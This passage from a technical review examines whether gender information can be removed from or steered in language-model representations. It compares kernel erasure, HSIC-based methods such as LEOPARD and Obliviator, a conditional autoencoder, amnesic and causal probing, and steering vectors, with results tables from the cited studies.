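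The average error is 1.81% of squared length, or about 13% of length, and the largest reported error is 7.94% of squared length, or about 28% of length. The average is higher than the 1% of squared length that the quadratic and cubic features contribute in the degree-3 kernel above. Ravfogel and colleagues do not report the error for that setting separately, but an error of average size would be large enough for all of those features to be wrong.

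Even a much smaller error can reveal the label. Suppose the network should leave every word with a component of 0 along the deleted direction, but leaves female words with 0.05 and male words with −0.05. For features of length 1, the squared error is only 0.0025, yet a cut-off at zero identifies every word's gender. Such a small difference would normally be hidden by other variation along the direction, but the erasure has removed that variation too. An SVM that penalises large weights might still miss the difference, which could be one reason recovery was easier at some kernel settings than at others.

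### Measuring all dependence with one kernel

At least in theory, a single kernel can find all the gender information in a set of vectors, despite the failed transfer.

Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Gretton, Fukumizu and Sriperumbudur (2009), in *Discussion of: Brownian distance covariance*, start from the theorem that X and Y are independent if and only if f(X) and g(Y) have zero covariance for every pair of bounded continuous functions f and g. Nobody can check every pair on a finite sample, but a suitable kernel makes the check possible by restricting f and g to functions of limited size in its feature space.

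The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) combines these covariances into one number. Let X be a word's vector and Y its label, let X′ and Y′ be those of a second word drawn independently, and let k and l be kernels for vectors and labels. Then

HSIC = E[k(X, X′)·l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)]·E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2E[ E[k(X, X′) | X]·E[l(Y, Y′) | Y] ].

The first term is large when words with similar vectors tend to have similar labels. If X and Y are independent, the three expectations all equal the same product, so the total is zero. HSIC is also the squared size of the covariance between the features of X and the features of Y.

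With n labelled words, Akbari and colleagues estimate it as

(1/n²)·trace(KHLH),

where K and L are the n × n tables of similarities between the vectors and between the labels. The matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones, subtracts the averages from a table's rows or columns. The trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The estimate is biased and usually comes out slightly above zero even for independent variables, so a test needs a baseline. Gretton and colleagues got one by shuffling one variable 200 times and recomputing HSIC.

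For a binary gender label, there is a simpler formula. Set Y to 1 for female and 0 for male, and let l(Y, Y′) = YY′. If p is the share of female words and m₁ and m₀ are the female and male average features, then

HSIC = p²(1 − p)²·‖m₁ − m₀‖².

With a linear kernel for the vectors, HSIC is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average vector, which is the condition for linear guardedness. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) notes that HSIC with linear kernels tests only linear relationships. To detect every kind of dependence, we need a characteristic kernel, which is one whose average features differ for any two different distributions.

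The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic at any bandwidth, which γ controls, but linear and polynomial kernels are not. *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (Gretton, 2015) shows that, under some technical conditions, HSIC detects every dependence between X and Y if the kernels for both are characteristic. If only one is characteristic, HSIC can miss a dependence. In Gretton's example, points are spread evenly around a circle, and the kernel for the vertical coordinate is linear. At any horizontal position, the vertical coordinates average to zero, so HSIC is zero even though the two coordinates depend on each other. This problem does not arise with a binary gender label, because its average determines its whole distribution.

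If HSIC between vectors and gender is exactly zero under one Gaussian kernel, male and female words have the same distribution of vectors, so no classifier can do better than always guessing the more common label. This includes classifiers outside the Gaussian feature space, such as those with an abrupt boundary. According to *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026), that space contains only functions with derivatives of every order.

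A characteristic kernel may need a very large sample to detect a difference between classes. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) explains that the Gaussian kernel's average features include all moments but shrink the higher ones towards zero. For classes A and B above, HSIC is 0 with polynomial kernels up to degree 3, but 16 with the kernel (xy + 1)⁴. With a Gaussian kernel, it is about 0.0009 if γ is 0.1 and 0.0000004 if γ is 0.01. Both are above zero, as the theory requires, but the second would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

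Gretton and colleagues tested HSIC on pairs of dependent but uncorrelated vectors, with up to four coordinates each and 128 to 2,048 samples. The test detected dependence more easily with more samples and fewer coordinates. GloVe vectors have 300 coordinates, so an HSIC estimate that looks like chance is much weaker evidence of independence than a true value of zero would be.

### Detecting gender is easier than removing it

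Ravfogel and colleagues' Gaussian and Laplace kernels were characteristic, so each could in principle detect all the gender information in the word vectors. Deleting a direction still did not remove that information, because equal averages have different implications before and after the conversion.

The method applies a projection P to each word's features Φ(x) so that the average of PΦ(x) is the same for both groups. The theorem about characteristic kernels requires equal averages of Φ(z), where z is an actual vector. The erased features PΦ(x) are usually not the features of any vector, so the theorem does not apply to them. They can have equal averages and still contain enough information to reconstruct x.

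The argument about feature lengths shows that no word changed by the deletion has an exact pre-image, meaning a z with Φ(z) = PΦ(x). If every word had one, the averages of Φ(z) would be equal across genders, and with an exact Gaussian kernel, z would be independent of gender. Deleting one direction would then defeat every classifier. This guarantee does not hold for the approximate pre-images the network produces, and the adversaries' success shows that they were not independent of gender.

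The conversion therefore affects whether gender is removed completely, because complete removal requires new vectors whose features have equal averages across genders. Akbari and colleagues aimed for this by training their method to reduce HSIC on its own output.

### What "no single kernel space" establishes

Ravfogel and colleagues accurately report that they did not find a single kernel space containing all the gender information in their experiment. This is a serious concern for anyone who hoped to protect vectors by applying this method with a standard kernel.

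We can infer much less from the result about how the vectors encode gender. One Gaussian kernel can detect all of the gender information, so the result doesn't show that each kernel space holds a part the others lack. It also doesn't show that the information is especially complicated, since a degree-3 polynomial was enough to recover it.

The experiment also doesn't show whether deleting more directions would help. Ravfogel and colleagues deleted only one, though they note that their construction extends to larger subspaces. With two labels, deleting one direction is enough to make the average features of the two groups equal. The method's linear adversary would then give little guidance about which further directions to delete.

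The broadest reading, that no suitable kernel exists, would rule out complete erasure by any method. Suppose someone found a function r that made the vectors independent of gender while preserving most of their other information. Let g(x) be 1 for female words and −1 for male words, and define

κ(x, y) = g(x)g(y) + k(r(x), r(y)),

where k is any kernel. The sum of two kernels is also a kernel. One of its features is g(x), and all the others depend only on r(x). Deleting that one direction would remove gender completely, and r(x) would already be an ordinary vector, so no pre-image network would be necessary. This kernel would be of no practical use, because building it requires the erasure function r in the first place. But it shows that a suitable kernel exists whenever complete erasure is possible.

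## Evidence from removing all statistical dependence

If a function can make vectors independent of gender while preserving most of their other information, gender is separable from the rest of the representation, even if the separation is not linear. Several groups have tried to learn such a function. With the best of these functions, classifiers predict gender from the transformed vectors with close to chance accuracy, but the amount of other information preserved varies greatly between methods and language models.

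### Earlier attempts

Kernel spectral removal (kSAL, 2023) deletes the directions in a kernel's feature space that covary most with the label. FaRM (2022) trains a neural network to spread out the vectors within each gender until they no longer group together. KRaM (2023) is a kernel version of FaRM.

Akbari and colleagues tested these and other earlier methods with stronger classifiers and found that none had removed gender completely. On BERT representations of biographies, after the best earlier method had been applied, a classifier could still predict gender with accuracy 8 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common gender. When BERT had first been fine-tuned to predict professions, the gap was 14 points.

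*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* raises the more basic objection that the functions FaRM and KRaM learn are still invertible, although training makes them nearly non-invertible. An invertible function removes no information, because its input can be recovered exactly from its output.

### Density matching and the size of the subspace

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, deletes a linear subspace but uses a nonlinear measure of dependence to choose it. This makes it a fairer test of the removal claim than R-LACE or LEACE, which aim to stop only linear classifiers. LEOPARD learns a matrix U whose r columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and the projection P = UUᵀ keeps only those r dimensions. Training minimises

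γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + ‖m₁ − m₀‖²,

where m₁ and m₀ are the average Gaussian-kernel features of the projected female and male vectors. The first term keeps the columns of U perpendicular, and γ sets its weight. For a binary label, the second term equals HSIC up to a constant factor, so its true value is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution.

LEOPARD uses the kernel only to measure dependence and deletes dimensions in the original space, so it doesn't need the pre-images that kernel erasure requires. It worked better when the researchers applied a version of LEACE first, because training on the kernel measure alone left some linear information behind.

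They tested it on 21,996 GloVe words labelled male-biased, female-biased or neutral by their position along a gender direction. The table shows how accurately a small neural network could then tell male-biased from female-biased words, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column gives the correlation between word similarities computed from the vectors and human similarity ratings.

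| Dimensions kept (of 300) | Gender accuracy | Match with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (no erasure) | 100% | 0.70 |
| 298 (LEACE only) | 96.3% | 0.69 |
| 250 | 80.6% | 0.68 |
| 200 | 65.2% | 0.64 |
| 150 | 55.9% | 0.64 |
| 125 | 51.8% | 0.64 |

They also erased gender from BERT vectors of biographies in Bias in Bios, a dataset with 28 professions. Always guessing the most common label gives 53.5% accuracy for gender and 33.5% for profession.

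| Dimensions kept (of 768) | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no erasure) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 767 (LEACE only) | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

These results are strong evidence against the removal claim, which requires a subspace much smaller than the whole space. LEOPARD brought a nonlinear classifier near chance only after deleting more than half of GloVe's dimensions and about four-fifths of BERT's. Accuracy falls gradually as more dimensions are deleted, with no sharp drop that would indicate the dimension of a gender subspace.

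The exact numbers are less certain, because gradient descent may have missed a smaller subspace that would work as well. The adversary was a standard scikit-learn network limited to 20 training iterations, so a stronger one might require deleting more dimensions. The deleted dimensions also hold information other than gender. The GloVe vectors matched human ratings almost as well after losing 175 dimensions, which suggests that both gender and general word meaning are spread across many directions.

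### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues allow the erasure to be nonlinear. Their method, Obliviator, passes vectors through a series of small neural networks, called encoders, and alternates between two steps.

In the first step, an encoder turns its input Xᵢ into an output Z. Training minimises

HSIC(Z, gender) − τ₁·HSIC(Z, X) − τ₂·HSIC(Z, Xᵢ) − τ₃·HSIC(Z, profession),

where X is the original vector and the τs are weights. The first term reduces the dependence of Z on gender, and the others preserve its dependence on the original vector, the current input and the profession. The unsupervised version has no profession labels, so it leaves out the last term.

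The second step rearranges Z so that its useful information is easier for the next encoder to keep. It searches a kernel feature space for the functions most strongly related to X, Xᵢ and, in the supervised version, profession, using only functions that have zero covariance with gender in the training data. It finds them by solving an eigenvector problem like the one in PCA. The values of these functions become the next encoder's input.

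The second step alone would have the same weakness as kernel erasure, which also achieved zero covariance in a feature space. The first step addresses this weakness by measuring how much the encoder's actual output depends on gender. Both steps seem necessary, since training a single encoder without the second step lowered the accuracy of gender prediction at first, but the accuracy then levelled off above chance.

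Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on Bias in Bios and on two sets of tweets in which the label to erase was race, inferred from dialect. For the biographies, they used vectors from BERT, GPT-2, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. Their adversaries were seven SVMs with Gaussian kernels and three training runs of a neural network with two hidden layers, and they reported the highest accuracy among the ten. Obliviator brought that accuracy close to chance, which is 53.7% for gender in their version of the biographies.

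The last few percentage points of gender accuracy took Obliviator the longest to remove. With BERT vectors and no profession labels, it lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 70% in 22 seconds, but it needed 324 seconds to go from 60% to roughly chance. Most of the information a classifier uses to predict gender is therefore easy to remove, but a small remainder is much harder to separate from the rest of the representation.

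### A conditional autoencoder

Ravfogel returned to the problem with Simai and Shaham in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They wanted a better way to preserve information, because a high HSIC between Z and X doesn't guarantee that Z retains much about X. Conversely, shrinking every value of Z by the same factor loses no information but can bring HSIC with a fixed Gaussian kernel close to zero.

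They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress and then rebuild their input. The encoder e turns a vector x into a code z = e(x) of 512 numbers. The decoder d receives both the code and the gender label c, and tries to rebuild x. Training minimises

‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ·HSIC(e(x), c),

averaged over the data, where λ sets the strength of erasure. Because the decoder gets the gender label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. The erased representation is the code, and decoding it with the other gender label gives a converted vector.

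The main theorem assumes that a vector's gender label, C, and everything else about it, U, together determine the vector X. It also assumes that U and C are independent and that no two combinations of them give the same vector. Under these assumptions, if the code Z is independent of C and the decoder rebuilds X perfectly, then Z contains as much information about X as any gender-independent code computed from X can.

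The proof uses entropy H, which measures uncertainty, and mutual information I(X; Z), which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. Since Z is computed from X and independent of C,

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

The encoder can't change the first term on the right. The second term is zero when the decoder rebuilds X perfectly, which makes the left side as large as possible. Under the theorem's assumptions, the left side then equals H(U), the uncertainty in everything other than gender. The theorem describes an ideal code but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

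### Why erasure costs other information

The assumption that U and C are independent is unrealistic for biographies, because U includes profession, which is associated with gender. The earlier example has equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, and 80% of surgeons and 20% of nurses are men. Suppose the code is 1 for male surgeons and female nurses, and 0 for male nurses and female surgeons. It equals 1 for 80% of men and 80% of women, so it is independent of gender. But the code and the gender label together determine the profession exactly, so the decoder can rebuild everything.

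But the code alone gives no information about profession, because the proportions of surgeons and nurses are the same among people with a 1 as among those with a 0. It records only whether someone's job is typical for their gender. The theorem still holds if U is typicality instead of profession, but that isn't the information an employer or researcher would want to keep.

No other gender-independent code could preserve profession perfectly here either. Predictions from such a code must be "surgeon" for the same share, a, of men and women. Since 80% of men are surgeons, at least |0.8 − a| of the predictions for men are wrong. Since 20% of women are surgeons, at least |a − 0.2| of the predictions for women are wrong. These error rates add up to at least 0.6, so the average error is at least 30% and accuracy can't exceed 70%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* credits Zhao and Gordon (2022) with demonstrating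 this kind of trade-off.

In an experiment by Akbari and colleagues, erasing dialect did more harm when dialect was more strongly correlated with sentiment. They varied the correlation in a set of tweets, then erased dialect until adversaries predicted it with 55% accuracy. In the 80% condition, 80% of happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of sad tweets were in Standard American English. The last column gives the result of the same argument as above, assuming equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and the same correlation in the test data.

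| Share of main dialect | Sentiment accuracy before | After | Upper limit under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 100% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 90% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 80% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 70% |

Erasure lowered performance by less than one point when sentiment and dialect were unrelated, and by almost 15 points when they were strongly associated. All results after erasure are well below the upper limit, but that limit doesn't account for mistakes a classifier would make anyway, so the true limit is probably lower. Akbari and colleagues also suggest that uneven samples give a biased estimate of dependence, which would make erasure less efficient.

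An experiment with the autoencoder used artificial data with three hidden coordinates, only one of which was related to the concept, and varied the strength of that dependence. The autoencoder kept a probe for the concept at chance accuracy at every level of dependence. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the related one became gradually harder to recover as the dependence increased.

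The next table shows profession accuracy on biographies after each method had brought gender accuracy to about the same level. The figures come from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession, no erasure | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
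| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | – | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 84.8% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | 83.4% | 81% | 66–74% |

On BERT, the autoencoder reduced profession accuracy by about 6 points, and Obliviator reduced it by about 20 to 24. Much of Obliviator's loss therefore came from the method rather than from an unavoidable link between gender and profession. The small loss on Llama is less impressive because gender accuracy there was still about 9 points above chance.

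The team behind this comparison has a competing method, and it reported the best of five training runs for every method. Akbari and colleagues described only a mild loss of profession accuracy on DeepSeek with the supervised version, but in this comparison accuracy fell from 84.8% to at best 70%. The difference between models does support their argument that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned more than a fixed link between gender and profession in the world.

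### Linear and nonlinear erasers compared

With gender accuracy at about 56% on BERT, profession accuracy was 65.5% after LEOPARD's linear projection and 74% after the autoencoder. LEOPARD was also tested against a weaker adversary, so the real gap may be larger. This suggests that a nonlinear map can separate gender from profession better than deleting a subspace. But Obliviator is also nonlinear, and without profession labels it kept only about 56% profession accuracy, so the training objective seems to matter at least as much as whether the map is linear.

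A nonlinear eraser's success doesn't show that gender is encoded nonlinearly, because the same network could also remove a label stored in a single coordinate. These networks also don't show where gender was encoded, because they replace the whole vector with a new representation and leave no deleted subspace to examine. LEOPARD does delete a subspace, but it is so large that it tells us little about how gender is encoded.

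### How close the results are to independence

An adversary can fail because it is hard to train. When Akbari and colleagues tried to erase gender with a single four-layer encoder, their neural-network adversaries did no better than chance, but an SVM on the same vectors reached about 80%, so the gender information was still there. The neural networks matched the SVM after Obliviator's second step reduced the number of dimensions.

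They therefore also looked at training accuracy. A flexible classifier can usually memorise its training examples if the two groups don't overlap. After Obliviator was applied, a network with five hidden layers barely beat chance even on the biographies it was trained on. This is better evidence of overlap than failure on new examples alone.

The fairness results suggest that some gender information remained. If the erased vectors were independent of gender, a profession classifier that used them would predict each profession equally often for men and women. On BERT, the average difference between these rates across the 28 professions fell only from 0.0204 to 0.0147. The differences sum to 0.57 before erasure and 0.41 after. With equal numbers of men and women, the best guess of gender from the predicted profession alone is right with probability one half plus a quarter of that sum, which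 is 64% before erasure and 60% after. An adversary's accuracy can be close to chance even when this much gender information remains, especially when one gender is more common. On one of the tweet datasets, the average difference fell much further, from 0.219 to 0.006.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports how well other types of classifier could predict gender from the autoencoder's codes. A four-layer network was 55.6% accurate, an SVM 54.3% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 56.8%, against a chance level of 53.7%. The researchers also ran a permutation test based on HSIC, but only on the tweets. If the codes were independent of dialect, about one in 20 tests would reject independence at the 5% significance level. None of 20 tests did with 1,000 tweets each, but with 5,000 tweets each, 13 did on one dataset and 10 on the other. Some dependence on dialect remained,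 although it took thousands of examples to detect. The same test for gender would be informative because the classifiers' small leads over chance don't show how much dependence is left.

### Converting gender instead of removing it

The autoencoder can also change the gender a vector encodes. To test this on Llama-2-7B, the researchers added a fixed cue to the end of each biography and replaced the final hidden state h at the last token with d(e(h), c′), where c′ is the target gender. As in the earlier mean-matching results, they measured how often the model preferred words of the target gender and how well new probes could recover the original gender. They also probed for profession. One of the methods they compared, MiMiC, matches both the mean and the covariance of the target group.

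| Method | States preferring target gender | Original gender recovered | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged states | – | 78.1% | 56.2% |
| Mean matching | 81.4% | 93.8% | 56.2% |
| Adding a vector | 92.6% | 99.3% | 56.2% |
| MiMiC | 90.2% | 89.1% | 54.4% |
| Autoencoder | 99.2% | 63.3% | 49.5% |

The autoencoder changed the preferred gender most often and was the only method that made the original gender harder to recover. However, some information about the original gender remained, and profession accuracy fell by 6.7 points. Adding a vector avoided this loss of accuracy and changed the preferred gender in more than nine out of ten states, but it made the original gender almost perfectly recoverable.

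Linear changes were also enough to make an existing classifier mislabel gender. A gender classifier trained on unchanged BERT vectors labelled 99.97% of female biographies male after they were converted by mean matching, compared with 99.92% after conversion by the autoencoder.

The autoencoder's advantage shrank when Llama-2-7B generated longer text. Replacing the state at every token caused reconstruction errors to accumulate, which raised perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is under the unmodified model) from 2.28 to 8.97. The researchers therefore kept the original state and added only the difference between its two decodings, one for each gender. This lowered perplexity to 2.46, but only 89.5% of states then favored the target gender. The number of words of the original gender in the generated text fell from 13 to zero. Adding a single vector instead gave a perplexity of 2.36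 and left three such words.

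## Evidence from interventions: which gender information a model uses

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports that adding a single vector changed which gender Llama-2-7B preferred, but new probes could still recover the original gender. The gender information a probe can read is therefore not the same as the information that determines the next word. To find out which information a model uses, researchers have to change its representations during a run and observe the output.

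### Removing a property and watching the predictions

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether BERT uses a property to predict words. If it does, removing the property should make its predictions worse. They ran INLP until a linear classifier could no longer predict the property, passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. They studied grammatical properties and named entities, not gender.

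Any large deletion damages a vector, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of those labels could account for the damage.

In the results below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any deletion was about 94%. The figures in brackets are the accuracy from always guessing the most common label.

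| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after removal | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
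| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear probe could find the start and end of phrases fairly well, but removing that information did not hurt the model's predictions. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the start and end information lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the damage from removing it. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase results show that a model can hold information without using it much.

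The evidence that BERT does use a property is weaker than it looks in the table, because INLP deletes more than it needs to. Removing 41 dependency labels takes at most 40 directions, by the theorem behind LEACE. INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after either deletion, so that version gives no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels.

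*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) points out that with any method that edits representations, which includes *Amnesic Probing*, researchers often can't guarantee that an edit changes only the property they are studying. The 2022 paper instead changes the grammatical gender or number of a noun in the text itself. This isolates the property but doesn't test whether a particular subspace encodes it.

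### What a concept subspace would have to contain

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask a question closer to the removal claim, whether a linear subspace holds all the information about a concept that a model uses in its predictions. They measure this information from the model's own next-word probabilities, without a separate classifier. To study grammatical number, for example, they compare the probabilities of singular verbs such as "walks" with those of plural verbs such as "walk".

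Testing whether an erasure removed all information about a concept is misleading when that concept is correlated with others. Suppose a model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, and stores grammatical number in one coordinate and the choice of verb in another. Deleting the number coordinate is the right erasure, but number can still be predicted from the verb, so passing the test would require deleting the verb too. The same problem arises for gender wherever it is associated with profession.

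Guerner and colleagues break the correlation by building vectors that the model would not normally produce. They take the part inside the candidate subspace from one context and the part outside it from another, then look at the resulting next-word probabilities. An ideal subspace meets four conditions:

- **Erasure:** the part outside gives no information about the concept.
- **Encapsulation:** the part inside gives all the information about the concept.
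- **Containment:** the part inside gives no other information about the next word.
- **Stability:** the part outside keeps all the other information about the next word.

They used LEACE to find a single direction for each concept and scored it on each condition, where 1 is ideal.

| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English verb number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
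| English verb number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| French grammatical gender, GPT-2 base | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

None of these directions held all the information that the predictions used. For verb number, the direction held a little over half of the information, and slightly less than a quarter was outside it. The rest disappeared when the parts inside and outside the direction came from different contexts. For French gender, more of the information was outside the direction (43%) than inside it (34%).

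The direction for verb number was still enough to control which verb form the models chose. When Guerner and colleagues replaced a representation's component along this direction with one from a context of the opposite number, both models chose the verb form matching the replacement almost as often as they had originally chosen the correct one. So a subspace can be enough to change a prediction while holding only about half of the relevant information.

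The same replacement failed for French gender. Guerner and colleagues attribute this to the French model being smaller than the English ones and having less training data, and they note that smaller English models also did worse on verb number. They could not tell whether the information outside the direction came from correlations that distorted LEACE's estimate or from nonlinear encoding. The result has limited bearing on the gender of people, because the test was whether the model chose "français" or "française" to agree with a noun.

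### Word pairs and the causal inner product

The direction used to read gender from a model's representations can differ from the direction used to steer it, even if gender is perfectly linear. Park and colleagues explain why and show how to convert one direction into the other. They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other. For example, gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

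In the subspace reading of the hypothesis, γ(queen) − γ(king) is a positive multiple of some vector γ̄, and so is the difference for every other male/female pair. The measurement reading follows from the formula for next-word probabilities:

log [P(queen)/P(king)] = λᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = a·λᵀγ̄,

where λ is the context vector and a is a positive number that depends on the pair. The vector γ̄ therefore works as a linear probe for whether the model will choose the female word. A trained probe could also exploit correlations. If French texts were mostly about men, it might treat French as a sign of maleness, but γ̄ would not.

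Intervening on gender requires another vector, λ̄, to add to the context representation. Adding it should raise the odds of female words without affecting separable concepts, so its dot product with the word direction γ̄ must be positive for gender and zero for those concepts. Suppose the word direction is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for English to French. Adding (1, 0) to a context representation would raise the odds of both female words and French words. Adding (1, −1) would raise only the odds of female words, because its dot product is 1 with the gender direction and 0 with the English-to-French direction.

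The causal inner product replaces the usual dot product uᵀv with uᵀMv, where the matrix M makes separable concepts perpendicular. In the example, M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying by M turns (1, 0) into (1, −1) and (1, 1) into (0, 1), the correct steering vectors for gender and language. With this inner product, the subspace, measurement and intervention interpretations describe the same structure.

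Training does not determine M, just as it does not determine lengths and angles in the argument by Yao and colleagues. Park and colleagues estimate M as Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors in the vocabulary. They assume that, for a randomly chosen word, the value of one concept gives little information about the value of a separable concept. Their conditions also leave the scale of each concept undetermined, and they set each scale to 1 without a principle for choosing that value.

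Tests of 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B compared the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen" for male to female. For 26 concepts, including male to female, the difference within each pair tended to align more closely with the average difference of the other pairs than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The male-to-female direction could not distinguish French contexts from Spanish ones, as expected. Adding the corresponding steering vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but barely changed the odds of the capitalized "King" against "king".

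The result for "Long live the" is less dramatic given that "Queen" and "queen" were already the third and fourth most likely words before the intervention. The smallest intervention that Park and colleagues tried was enough to put "Queen" first.

### What the last-layer results leave open

Much of this steering result follows from the formula. Adding αλ̄ to any context changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by exactly αλ̄ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)), so the change is linear in α and, for a given α, the same for every text. The experiment shows that LLaMA-2's output vectors for gendered words are arranged consistently. It does not show how the model determines from a text that the monarch is a woman. That happens in earlier layers, which Park and colleagues say they do not address.

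The near-perpendicular directions are also weak evidence. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2-7B, so almost any two unrelated vectors would be nearly perpendicular. Lee and colleagues add that multiplying by the inverse covariance can itself make random vectors nearly perpendicular, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Chance could therefore explain why a gender vector does not affect capitalisation, though it does not explain the clearly nonzero inner products between related concepts such as verb forms.

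A further objection is that the method needs concepts with contrasting pairs of single tokens, and that one pair can correspond to several concepts (*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, 2025). Gender has many such pairs, but some differ in more than gender. A queen may be a ruler or a ruler's wife, for instance, while a king is nearly always a ruler.

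### Good probes can be poor steering directions

In earlier layers, the difference between probing and steering has to be measured experimentally. Sadeghi and Becker's tests, described at the start, used LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The best direction for steering almost always differed from the best one for probing.

How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages did, with the same disturbance to unrelated text. For sentiment, the best probe's direction worked about as well as the difference of averages (99% to 111%). The difference of averages was a worse probe in every case, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best probe. Gender could resemble either concept.

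Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how a probe can be accurate but useless for steering. They study linear regression, with axes along the principal components of the hidden states. The probe's weight on an axis v is then

w = cov(v, f) / (σ² + ρ/n),

where cov(v, f) is the covariance between the states' coordinate on v and the target f, σ² is the variance along v, n is the number of examples, and ρ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose that two axes both have a tiny covariance of 0.001 with the target. Without a penalty, an axis with a variance of 1 gets a weight of 0.001, while one with a variance of 0.00001 gets a weight of 100. The probe may therefore point mostly along axes on which the states barely vary, whether or not the model uses them.

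Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with people's years of birth. They copied the component along a probe's direction from one person's hidden state into another's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match the first person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention. With a well-chosen penalty it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained directly to change the output. The unpenalised probe had by far the lowest error at predicting the year, but they measured this on the examples they had used to fit it, so some of its advantage may be memorisation.

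INLP erases gender information by deleting the direction its latest classifier uses, but the model may hardly use that direction. If the output then stays the same, the model might not use gender information, or the deletion might have missed the information it uses. Choosing a direction by its effect on the output avoids this ambiguity.

### When steering vectors fail

Steering along the difference of averages often works on average but fails on some inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied why, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between hidden states for answers that matched the behaviour or trait and answers that didn't. Steering was more reliable when the differences being averaged pointed in similar directions,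 and when the two groups of states were better separated along the vector.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. This is plausible, but a dataset that mixes several behaviours would also give differences that point in different directions, even if the model represented each behaviour linearly. Differences between male and female words point in fairly similar directions, so if Braun is right, gender should be easier to steer than most personality traits. We can't assume the same for gender stereotypes, which don't come in neat pairs.

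Braun also built steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. If this also holds for gender, a successful steering vector shows that the model responds to that direction, but not that it is the gender direction.

### Gender interventions in recent models

Recent experiments on gender suggest that the effect of an intervention depends on where in the model it is made. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) studied a search model based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The study added multiples of a male-versus-female vector at the embeddings, where text enters the model, and at late attention heads, then compared the scores of paired male and female documents.

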